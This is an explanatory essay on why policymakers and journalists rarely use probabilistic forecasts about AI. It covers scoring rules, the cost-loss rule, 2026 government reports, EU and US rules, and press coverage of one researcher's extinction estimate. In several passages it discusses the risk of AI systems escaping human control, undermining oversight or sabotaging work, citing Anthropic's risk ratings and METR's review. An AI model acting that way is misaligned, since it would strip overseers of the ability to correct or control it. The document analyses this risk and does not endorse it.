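# Why probabilistic forecasts rarely enter policy and press decisions about AI

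## What a probabilistic forecast is and why it might be ignored

A probabilistic forecast gives the numerical chance that a defined event will happen by a given date. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades. Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* traces the modern form to a 1920 paper on rain, and the US Weather Bureau added a percentage chance of rain to its official nationwide forecasts in 1965. More recently, researchers, forecasting websites and AI systems have begun to publish probabilities about AI itself, such as the chance that machines will match people at most work by some year, or that AI will cause a catastrophe. Many of these forecasts are free to read, but the people who might act on them mostly don't. Governments seldom put such numbers in their papers on AI, and mostly write in words or describe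 possible futures instead. Newspapers do print probabilities, but mostly the personal guesses of well-known insiders.

### Event, date and number

One question in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015 was whether Turkey would release Abdullah Ocalan, a jailed Kurdish rebel leader, before 1 April 2013. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives it as a typical example. The question specifies the event and the date, and the forecaster supplies the probability. But someone still has to settle in advance whether house arrest would count as release. The written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened are called resolution criteria. For American rain forecasts, the rule is at least a hundredth of an inch of rain at a particular measuring point during the forecast period.

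A verbal probability expresses the chance in words such as "likely" or "remote". At a conference session that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) wrote up, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that experts like to speak of "a distinct possibility", a phrase that can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Often the event is vague as well. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* complains of messages that attach words like "rare" to outcomes like "environmental damage", so that nobody can ever tell whether the prediction came true. (The figures for p(doom) in headlines, meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, have a number but often no date.)

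A scenario describes a possible future, usually without a probability, and serves a different purpose from a forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that much of the value comes from experts and decision makers thinking a problem through together, which a forecast number can't replace.

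A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another event occurs or a policy is adopted. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if a licensing law passes, and the chance if it doesn't.

### Keeping score

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have been right. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%. A set of forecasts can still be wrong, and the usual check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

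The most common overall score comes from a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure, so older papers have scores running from 0 to 2.)

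Squaring the gap has a useful consequence: honesty pays. Suppose the real chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and if her belief matches the true chance, the first is zero only when she states that belief. For events with a true chance of 70%, honest forecasts average a score of 0.21, where lower is better. Raising those forecasts to 90% worsens the average to 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% every time. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

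A single forecast tells you very little about a forecaster's skill. If one forecaster correctly says 70% and another always says 50%, the better forecaster gets the worse score on a single event 30% of the time. She still scores worse about 15% of the time over ten independent events, and about 1% of the time over a hundred. This example is fairly favorable for telling forecasters apart, because the difference in skill is large and the events resolve quickly. It takes far longer to compare forecasters on rare events, and for a catastrophe that can happen only once, there may never be a track record to use.

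Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a dry day for a picnic. Brier's worked example uses ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Saying 30% each time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecaster told wet days from dry ones fairly well and got a better score, about 0.10.

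### Where the numbers come from

Many forecasts start from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. To estimate the chance that Ocalan will be freed in a given year, one could count how often governments free jailed rebel leaders, or how often Turkey does. The two rates may differ, and choosing between them takes judgement. The choice is harder for advanced AI because it is so new.

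Crowd forecasting means combining many people's probabilities. The simplest way is to average them. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the averaged forecast can't do worse than the members' average score. Suppose one person gives an event 60% and another gives it 90%. If it happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while their combined forecast of 75% scores about 0.063. If it doesn't happen, the combined forecast beats their average score by the same margin. The other common way is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that would pay $1 trades at 34 cents, people read the price as a 34% chance.

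Some people are reliably better at forecasting than others. The Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the intelligence tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, it picked the top 2% of its volunteers each year, called them superforecasters and grouped them in teams. If their first-year results had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* records that they didn't, two years running. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit the win to these teams, training against common biases, incentives for careful thinking, and better formulas for combining answers. The word superforecaster now covers anyone with a record of top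 accuracy in scored tournaments.

AI systems have caught up with superforecasters. ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters, uses an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. Harford gives the autumn 2026 figures as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to every event on a list, all of which then happened, would score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10. That is much better than guessing but far from perfect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the human answers date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a similar result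 when humans and bots answered the same questions. Ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the best ten bots, but by a margin far too small to distinguish from chance.

According to the blogger Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, getting a custom forecast until recently meant hiring a team of superforecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. Now anyone can ask an AI system. Expense may help explain why policy papers from 2020 contained no forecasts, but it explains little about why those from late 2026 don't. The exception is conditional questions, on which AI systems did significantly worse in a test about a year before Alexander wrote.

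### When a decision turns on the number

The cost-loss rule is the standard way to connect a probability with an action. Wilks traces its usual form to a 1950 paper by Thompson. For example, a builder about to pour concrete can cover the site for *C* = $1,000, which prevents all rain damage. Rain on an uncovered pour costs *L* = $10,000.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $1,000 | $1,000 |
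| Don't cover | $10,000 | $0 |

If the chance of rain is *p*, covering the site costs *C* whether or not it rains, and leaving it open costs *pL* on average. So the builder should cover the site when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*. Her threshold is 10%. At a 7% chance of rain, the expected loss is $700 and she should leave the site open, but at 15% the loss rises to $1,500 and she should cover it.

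She only needs to know which side of her threshold the probability falls on, so a dispute between 5% and 15% affects her decision but one between 40% and 90% does not. If covers cost $10, the threshold would be 0.1%, and she would put one on almost every time without looking at a forecast. If they cost $9,900, she would almost never use one. Wilks shows that the value of a forecast falls towards zero as *C*/*L* approaches either 0 or 1. It peaks when *C*/*L* equals the ordinary frequency of the event, because past averages are then least helpful in choosing.

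The rule also shows what a reader loses when a forecaster replaces the probability with a yes-or-no warning. The forecaster then in effect makes the reader's decision without knowing the reader's costs. In Wilks's illustrative set of forecasts, it rains 30% of the time. With those forecasts, the builder would spend $1,000 per pour if she covered every one. If she covered only when the forecaster announced rain, at a probability of 50% or above, her average cost would rise to $1,180, because it would rain on too many of the uncovered days that had a 20% or 40% chance. If she saw the probabilities and used her own threshold, her average cost would fall to $710.

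The builder's decision is simpler than a policy decision. Her stakes are in dollars and she cares only about the average cost, whereas someone who feared a ruinous loss would cover at a lower probability. She can also trust the forecast to be calibrated, and her cover always works, while few policies do. Suppose a measure only lowers the chance of disaster from *p* to *r*. Acting now costs *C* + *rL* on average and not acting costs *pL*, so the measure is worth taking when (*p* − *r*)*L* > *C*. The decision therefore depends on the *reduction* in risk, which a single probability doesn't give. Sarma and colleagues likewise complain that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance.

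Suppose that expert estimates of the risk of some disaster run from 1% to 20%, and that a measure would halve the risk. The measure then lowers the risk by between half a percentage point and ten points. If it costs a thousandth of the loss the disaster would cause, it is worth taking on every estimate. If it costs a fifth of the loss, it isn't worth taking on any of them. If it costs a twentieth, it is worth taking only if the risk is above 10%, so the government needs to know which estimates are right. An official considering only cheap measures could therefore safely ignore the disagreement over the risk.

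### Four explanations

*Communicating Uncertainty* lists reasons experts give for keeping their uncertainty to themselves: numbers would suggest more precision than the experts have, the audience wouldn't understand, and critics would punish them for candour. The complaint from Sarma and colleagues is a fourth possible explanation for the neglect of AI forecasts, and each of the four leads to a different prediction.

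One possible explanation is that people misread the numbers. If this were the main cause, officials and journalists should do badly when researchers test them on what a percentage means, and clearer presentation or a little training should noticeably increase their use of forecasts. A variant is that experts only believe readers can't understand the numbers, in which case readers should do better on these tests than the experts expected.

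One explanation is incentives, since people lose by using probabilities. Tetlock said of eminent forecasters who commit to a number, "The best they can do is tie". If he is right that incentives are the main cause, the same person would give a probability in private or anonymously but remove it from anything signed. Unknown forecasters would give numbers more readily than famous ones. People would also keep giving numbers where a rule requires everyone to, but stop after an embarrassing miss where there is no such rule.

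Institutions may ignore probabilistic forecasts because the numbers are not well founded, in which case they are right to do so. If this is the reason, we would expect forecasts to be used in fields that have scored thousands of them and ignored in fields that have scored few, however numerate the audience and however safe the official's job. Within AI, we would expect forecasts for next year to be adopted before forecasts for 2050. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting of human-level AI lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, so we would expect institutions to neglect it for now.

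**Relevance.** Forecasts may be ignored because they address questions that nobody has to decide. In that case, even accurate forecasts that everyone understands and can safely quote would go unused, and changing the questions would help more than improving the forecasts. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, urged his colleagues at the Harvard session to start with the questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature, where researchers often start. If relevance is the main obstacle, conditional forecasts tied to a pending decision should find users where headline probabilities have not.

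Much of the evidence will fit more than one of these explanations. An agency may drop its forecasts after a 30% event happens because readers took 30% to mean "no", or because its director was tired of answering calls about them. Rain forecasts may succeed because they have a long record, or because everyone has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Cases where only one thing changed, such as the wording of the question or the name on the forecast, can help separate the explanations.

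## Probabilities in official documents on AI

Experts writing official papers on AI give some numerical forecasts, mostly about test scores, electricity and productivity. They use words instead of numbers to describe the likelihood of a catastrophe or of AI systems escaping human control.

Four publications from 2026 show the pattern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science for governments, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the first from a panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in 2025. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes possible futures for AI.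 The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also describes possible futures, for British civil servants.

| Source | Event or quantity | Number | Date | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | AI scores on a hard mathematics test | 50% chance of reaching 55%, then 75% | 2027, 2030 | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | Six years of AI progress within two | 20% or 8%, depending on the forecasters | "Next few years" | None |
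| Bengio and colleagues | Loss of control over AI | None | None | None |
| United Nations | US productivity growth | Median of 1.2% a year | 2030 | None |
| United Nations | Catastrophic outcomes | None ("may") | None | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Four scenarios for AI progress | None | 2030 | A baseline for planning |
| Government Office for Science | Five scenarios for AI and society | None | 2030 | Testing policies |

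### Numbers for test scores, words for catastrophe

The 2026 edition of the Safety Report added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. One concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI systems would solve 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Anyone can check a forecast like this, and within months it looked far too cautious. In July the United Nations panel put the best FrontierMath score at 88%, up from 19% in January 2025, on a set that includes harder problems than the forecast covered.

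One miss can't show that the experts are badly calibrated, but it gives readers a reason to expect faster progress next time. Bengio and colleagues also write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, a claim that no outcome could count against.

Another forecast in the report is closer to a policy question. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. A government could use that conditional forecast to identify a warning sign and judge roughly how worried to be on seeing it, but the forecast comes with no suggested response.

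In the report, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is fairly close to a defined event, although someone would have to settle what "extremely costly" means. Bengio and colleagues write only that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it would be. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to disagreement about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They also write that governments started the series so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk, but the report describes only the severity of loss of control and gives no estimate of its likelihood.

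Disagreement alone can't explain the missing number, because the same report prints 20% and 8% side by side. The United Nations panel reports an even wider disagreement among economists, whose forecasts for AI's economic effect run from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. Yet on catastrophe, the panel writes only that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain autonomy, without giving a level before or after that growth.

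A better explanation is that the numbers would lack good grounds. Past data exist for test scores and productivity, but no one has ever lost control of an AI system in the sense the report intends. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimation as a gap in the evidence. They also note that older safety-critical industries often must give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, which AI developers can't yet do. This explanation is only partial, because Bengio and colleagues do give a probability for six years of AI progress happening in two, which would also be unprecedented.

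### The evidence dilemma

Both international reports describe an "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. Governments that act early may lock in a useless or harmful policy, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks. The United Nations panel puts the second danger more strongly, warning that it might be too late to intervene by the time the evidence exists.

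Probabilities are meant for decisions that can't wait for proof. Under the cost-loss rule, a builder covers her concrete once rain is likely enough. Bengio and colleagues come close to asking the same question when they write that it is difficult to tell when the chance of a model undermining control is high enough to justify mandatory safeguards. Answering it requires a probability, as well as the cost of the safeguards and how well they work.

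Neither group recommends policies, so neither has a threshold to compare a probability with. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, argued at the United Nations launch briefing in July that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. That's a fair reason to leave out recommendations, but a poor one for leaving out probabilities. Weather services publish a chance of rain without advising builders whether to pour concrete. If anything, a probability is more neutral than a phrase like "merits attention", because it leaves the government to weigh the consequences, while the phrase already hints at what the government should do.

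How the panel reaches agreement may matter more. At the same briefing its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 experts have to agree, the text moves towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. All 40 could sign a sentence saying that a catastrophe may happen, whether they privately put the chance at 1% or 50%, but they could not all sign a single percentage. The panel could still have published the spread of its members' estimates, as it did with the economists.

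### Scenarios without odds

Hobbs and colleagues describe four paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems do many tasks that take people hours but remain unreliable. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Each path comes with a historical parallel. Stalled progress would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Accelerating progress would resemble the improvement in DNA sequencing after 2000. These parallels help a reader picture each outcome, but they can't serve as a reference class for estimating how often technologies stall, because they were picked to illustrate the outcomes.

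Bengio and colleagues, summarising this work, call all four scenarios plausible. Suppose a government is considering a retraining scheme that would help only if AI progress accelerates, and that costs a tenth of the losses it would then prevent. By the cost-loss rule, the scheme is worth having if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. One official might read "plausible" as 2% and another as 30%, so they would reach opposite decisions. Scenarios work best when officials don't need the odds, as with a scheme that would pay for itself in all four.

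The Government Office for Science gives the fullest reasons for leaving out probabilities. It says the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that "uncertainty cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". It also warns that its five scenarios overlap, so the real future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another.

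The overlap between the scenarios is a good reason not to assign them probabilities. Two of them are "Augmented Growth", in which labour markets adapt, and "Transformation Economy", in which AI displaces many workers. If Britain in 2030 had some of both, nobody could say which forecast had come true. But the five scenarios rest on three levels of AI ability that are much easier to tell apart: AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. With some work on the definitions, forecasters could assign a probability to each level.

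The argument from deep uncertainty is weaker. The Office rewrote its whole evidence base because AI had changed so much since its first scenarios in 2023, so collecting more data evidently does help. It also makes many judgements about likelihood, but in words instead of numbers. It writes that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 than they do now, and it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated.

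For the 2023 set, the Office started with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes and cut them to 13 by removing incoherent ones. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so readers also can't treat a scenario's inclusion as a sign that it is probable. Those criteria are sensible for testing a policy against surprises, and the Office reports that departments across government have used the scenarios and regularly ask for them. The Office is describing its own success, but this is still more evidence of use than there is for any of the numerical forecasts in the table.

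The British government already publishes rough probabilities for rare disasters and has civil servants who know how to read them. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2025) sorts emergencies into five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%. Each band applies to a described worst case within a fixed period, and a pandemic is in the 5–25% band. The register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, and doesn't assign bands to chronic risks. For AI, the government lacks an agreed event with a beginning and an end that it could place in a band.

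### What companies must estimate

The European Union comes closest to asking for probabilities of harm from AI. Under its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk. They can give these estimates as numbers, such as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or as a rating such as "moderate".

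The Code also asks for forecasts about capabilities. Signatories divide each risk into tiers, mainly according to what a model can do, and estimate when they will build a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Such a forecast dates an event that has a practical consequence, because a higher tier calls for stronger safeguards. It will also resolve within a few years, so a regulator could learn which companies forecast well. But the safeguards depend mainly on whether a model has reached a tier, which tests can measure, and much less on anyone's estimate of the chance of disaster.

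American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no threshold for likelihood, so each company decides what counts as material. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and reports of serious incidents but, like SB 53, does not require probability estimates.

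### "Low" and "very low"

When free to choose, companies have mostly described risks in words rather than probabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (models acting against human intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

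The change from "very low" to "low" could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 1% to 5%, and for a catastrophe the difference is enormous. If a safeguard costs a thousandth of the loss it would reliably prevent, the cost-loss threshold is 0.1%, meaning the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of the loss is higher than that. The word "low" could easily cover chances on both sides of this threshold.

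The same vagueness makes outside checks harder to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Although METR and Anthropic both describe the risk as low, their estimates of its probability might still differ by a factor of ten.

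On the other hand, readers learn something from METR's explanation that they wouldn't learn from 0.5% alone. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, it may not stay low when the next model arrives. The best rating would include both the reasons and a number. But a company has little to gain from adding the number, since critics would quote even a small chance of catastrophe for years, while a rating of "low" attracts little press attention.

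### What the published papers leave out

Published documents can't show which numbers officials see in private. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 but didn't publish them until April 2025. Intelligence analysts or government testing teams may also give ministers probabilities that are never published. Companies withhold material too. Anthropic gave outside reviewers both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Under the EU Code, companies send their risk estimates to the regulator and need to publish at most a summary. The absence of probabilities from public papers is therefore good evidence about how governments explain their AI policies, but much weaker evidence about how they choose them.

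Officials occasionally give a probability in public. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told *The New York Times* in 2023 that her p(doom) was about 15%. This was a personal guess with no date, and she gave it in answer to a journalist's question rather than in a government paper.

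## Probabilities of AI catastrophe in the news

Newspapers and broadcasters cite probabilities of AI catastrophe far more readily than governments do. In September 2026, one researcher's personal estimate appeared in news reports on four continents within days. Most reporters got the percentage right, but several omitted or changed its deadline, and they could tell readers little about where the number came from.

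The story began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had trained models there and at OpenAI for three years, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Hubinger's full post, in which he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

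### One post, many versions

Much of the international coverage came from a single BBC article. GDN Online in Bahrain and Nairobi Law Monthly in Kenya printed nearly the same text, and ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) summarised it for readers in Ukraine. Seeing the figure in several of these outlets was therefore not independent confirmation of it.

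Headlines kept different parts of the estimate. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes the ten-year limit, and the line beneath it compares the chance with the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), gives the number but not the limit. City AM's, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, gives neither, and KFBK News Radio's, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), replaces both with "Soon".

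Some of the smaller changes also alter the meaning of the estimate. Maxwell's headline turns "more than 10%" into 10%, but Hubinger had given only a lower bound, which is consistent with 11% or 60%. Maxwell also summarises the estimate as the chance of extinction "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's post. His figure already allows for whatever safeguards people manage to adopt, and his figure for a world without them would presumably be higher. Red Hot Cyber quoted him as thinking that "the percentage will exceed 10%" within the decade, which turns a chance of extinction into a prediction that the chance will rise.

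OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, opens with an AI-generated summary that replaces a numerical probability with the statement that Anthropic's alignment lead "echoed concerns".

With few exceptions, journalists and editors either reproduced the percentage correctly or left it out. This counts against the idea that the press neglects forecasts because journalists can't understand percentages. They had more trouble with the event and the date being forecast.

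### From 2036 to 2030

The headline of the Irish Times opinion column *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raises the question of whether to bother investing in a pension. The line below it gives the odds of humans still existing by 2030 as "almost 90 per cent". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's post correctly but a few lines later describes the same figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

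"Within the next decade" most naturally means by September 2036. Hubinger later clarified his post. According to Gaydio, a British radio station, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself. Neither Gaydio nor Red Hot Cyber, which also covered the clarification, reported that he changed the deadline.

The earlier date probably came from Coxon, who had given no probability. Hubinger had begun by calling Coxon correct, and SiliconANGLE wrote that Hubinger had "reaffirmed" Coxon's remark about the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens by attributing to three Anthropic researchers a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The forecast "10% by 2030" combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's number, and neither of them made it. It misstates Hubinger's view, but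 the error is understandable because he did endorse the claim that AI *could* kill everyone by then.

The difference is large. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance by September 2036 would imply a chance of about 4% by the end of 2030. Conversely, 10% by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% by 2036. (Hubinger's own figure for 2030 might be higher or lower than 4%, since he expects the danger to come from future systems and nobody knows when those will arrive.)

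The error hardly matters for the pension. A 10% chance of not living to collect the money reduces its expected value by about a tenth, and saving still makes sense for most people who were already going to save. A reader of the Irish Times could understand the number perfectly and still have no way to act on it.

### Reasons and rival estimates

The BBC reported that Hubinger "did not spell out" how AI might wipe out humanity. Gaydio quoted him as saying that AI's improvement of itself "is happening faster than we thought", which is a reason to worry but doesn't explain why he would say 10% rather than 3% or 30%. Hubinger had explained his thinking at more length the previous year in an essay posted under his username, evhub. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and argues that alignment will get harder. A reporter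 could have used the essay to explain why someone who thinks well of today's models fears later ones.

Several journalists reported other estimates alongside Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that influential people in AI had been giving similar numbers for years, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects more of them. The table shows some of the estimates circulating that month.

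| Person | Probability | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Maxwell |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | None | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | About 20% | "Doom" | None | Scribner |
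| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | "Doom" | None | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | None | Scribner |

Printing the figures together is better than printing one alone, because it shows how far people disagree. But some of the disagreement may not be real. Scribner warns that "doom" means extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Amodei's 25%, which he gave to Axios in 2025, is the chance of things going really badly, and that includes outcomes that leave many people alive. Extinction would surely count too, so one person could hold both Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's "over 10%" for extinction without contradiction.

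The press usually reports Hinton's figure without his opinion of it. He has given odds of 10–20% since he left Google in 2023. In August 2026, according to Scribner, he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports a BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Scribner printed the caveat next to the number, but Axios's article on the wider debate gave Hinton's range without it.

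Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, mostly described the risk of catastrophe in words. He wrote on joining that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November, summarises him as seeing a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The full headline, "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", omits the 1 in 3. Experts in the official papers similarly use numbers for what AI will be able to do and words for whether it will end in catastrophe.

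Forecasts pooled from many people, or from forecasters with scored records, got much less prominence than insiders' estimates. Scribner's article includes a chart from an expert survey, in which the average chances of various catastrophic harms by 2030 run from 12.8% to 21.5%. Shendruk shows the results of a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, where the highest median for extinction by 2100 in any group was 4.75%, but only to dismiss them. Harford mentions a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. That is less than a twentieth of the figure in the Irish Times headline, and for a less extreme event. All these numbers appeared as supporting material in articles that the insiders' remarks had prompted, where the main news was one man's estimate. A full count of the coverage might turn up exceptions.

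### Why one man's guess was news

A news story usually needs an event and a person to quote. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) leads with Coxon leaving his job. When a panel's median estimate rises from 4% to 5%, there is no comparable event to report, and there may be no one whose motives or private fears a reporter can ask about.

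That can't be the whole explanation, because earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares views on X. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had turned against data centres, which made people more willing to listen to warnings about the companies building them. He also describes what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true.

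Coxon's post had no probability in it at all. Hubinger's, which did, had drawn about 10 million views when the BBC wrote its report. The counts come from different moments, and Hubinger was replying to a post that was already famous, so they don't show that the number put people off. They do show that a warning about AI can spread perfectly well without one. What Hubinger added may have been his position as much as his percentage. He was still in charge of alignment science at the company Coxon had just left. (Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026), a South African report, lost this point by calling him a former employee.)

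Reporters relied on industry insiders before this episode. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that research finds AI reporting "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes their claims at face value. Reporters in September 2026 were less credulous. The BBC quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who suspected that some of the alarm was "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' stock market debuts. But sceptics were still reacting to a subject that insiders had chosen.

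How often the press quotes experts is a poor guide to how accurate their forecasts are. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported on 284 experts who had made forecasts about politics and economics over nearly two decades. Those in most demand from the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock's explanation was that experts who fit everything into one big idea are livelier guests but forecast less accurately. This was a correlation among political commentators, and it doesn't show that Hubinger is wrong, especially as reporters quoted him because of his job, not his manner.

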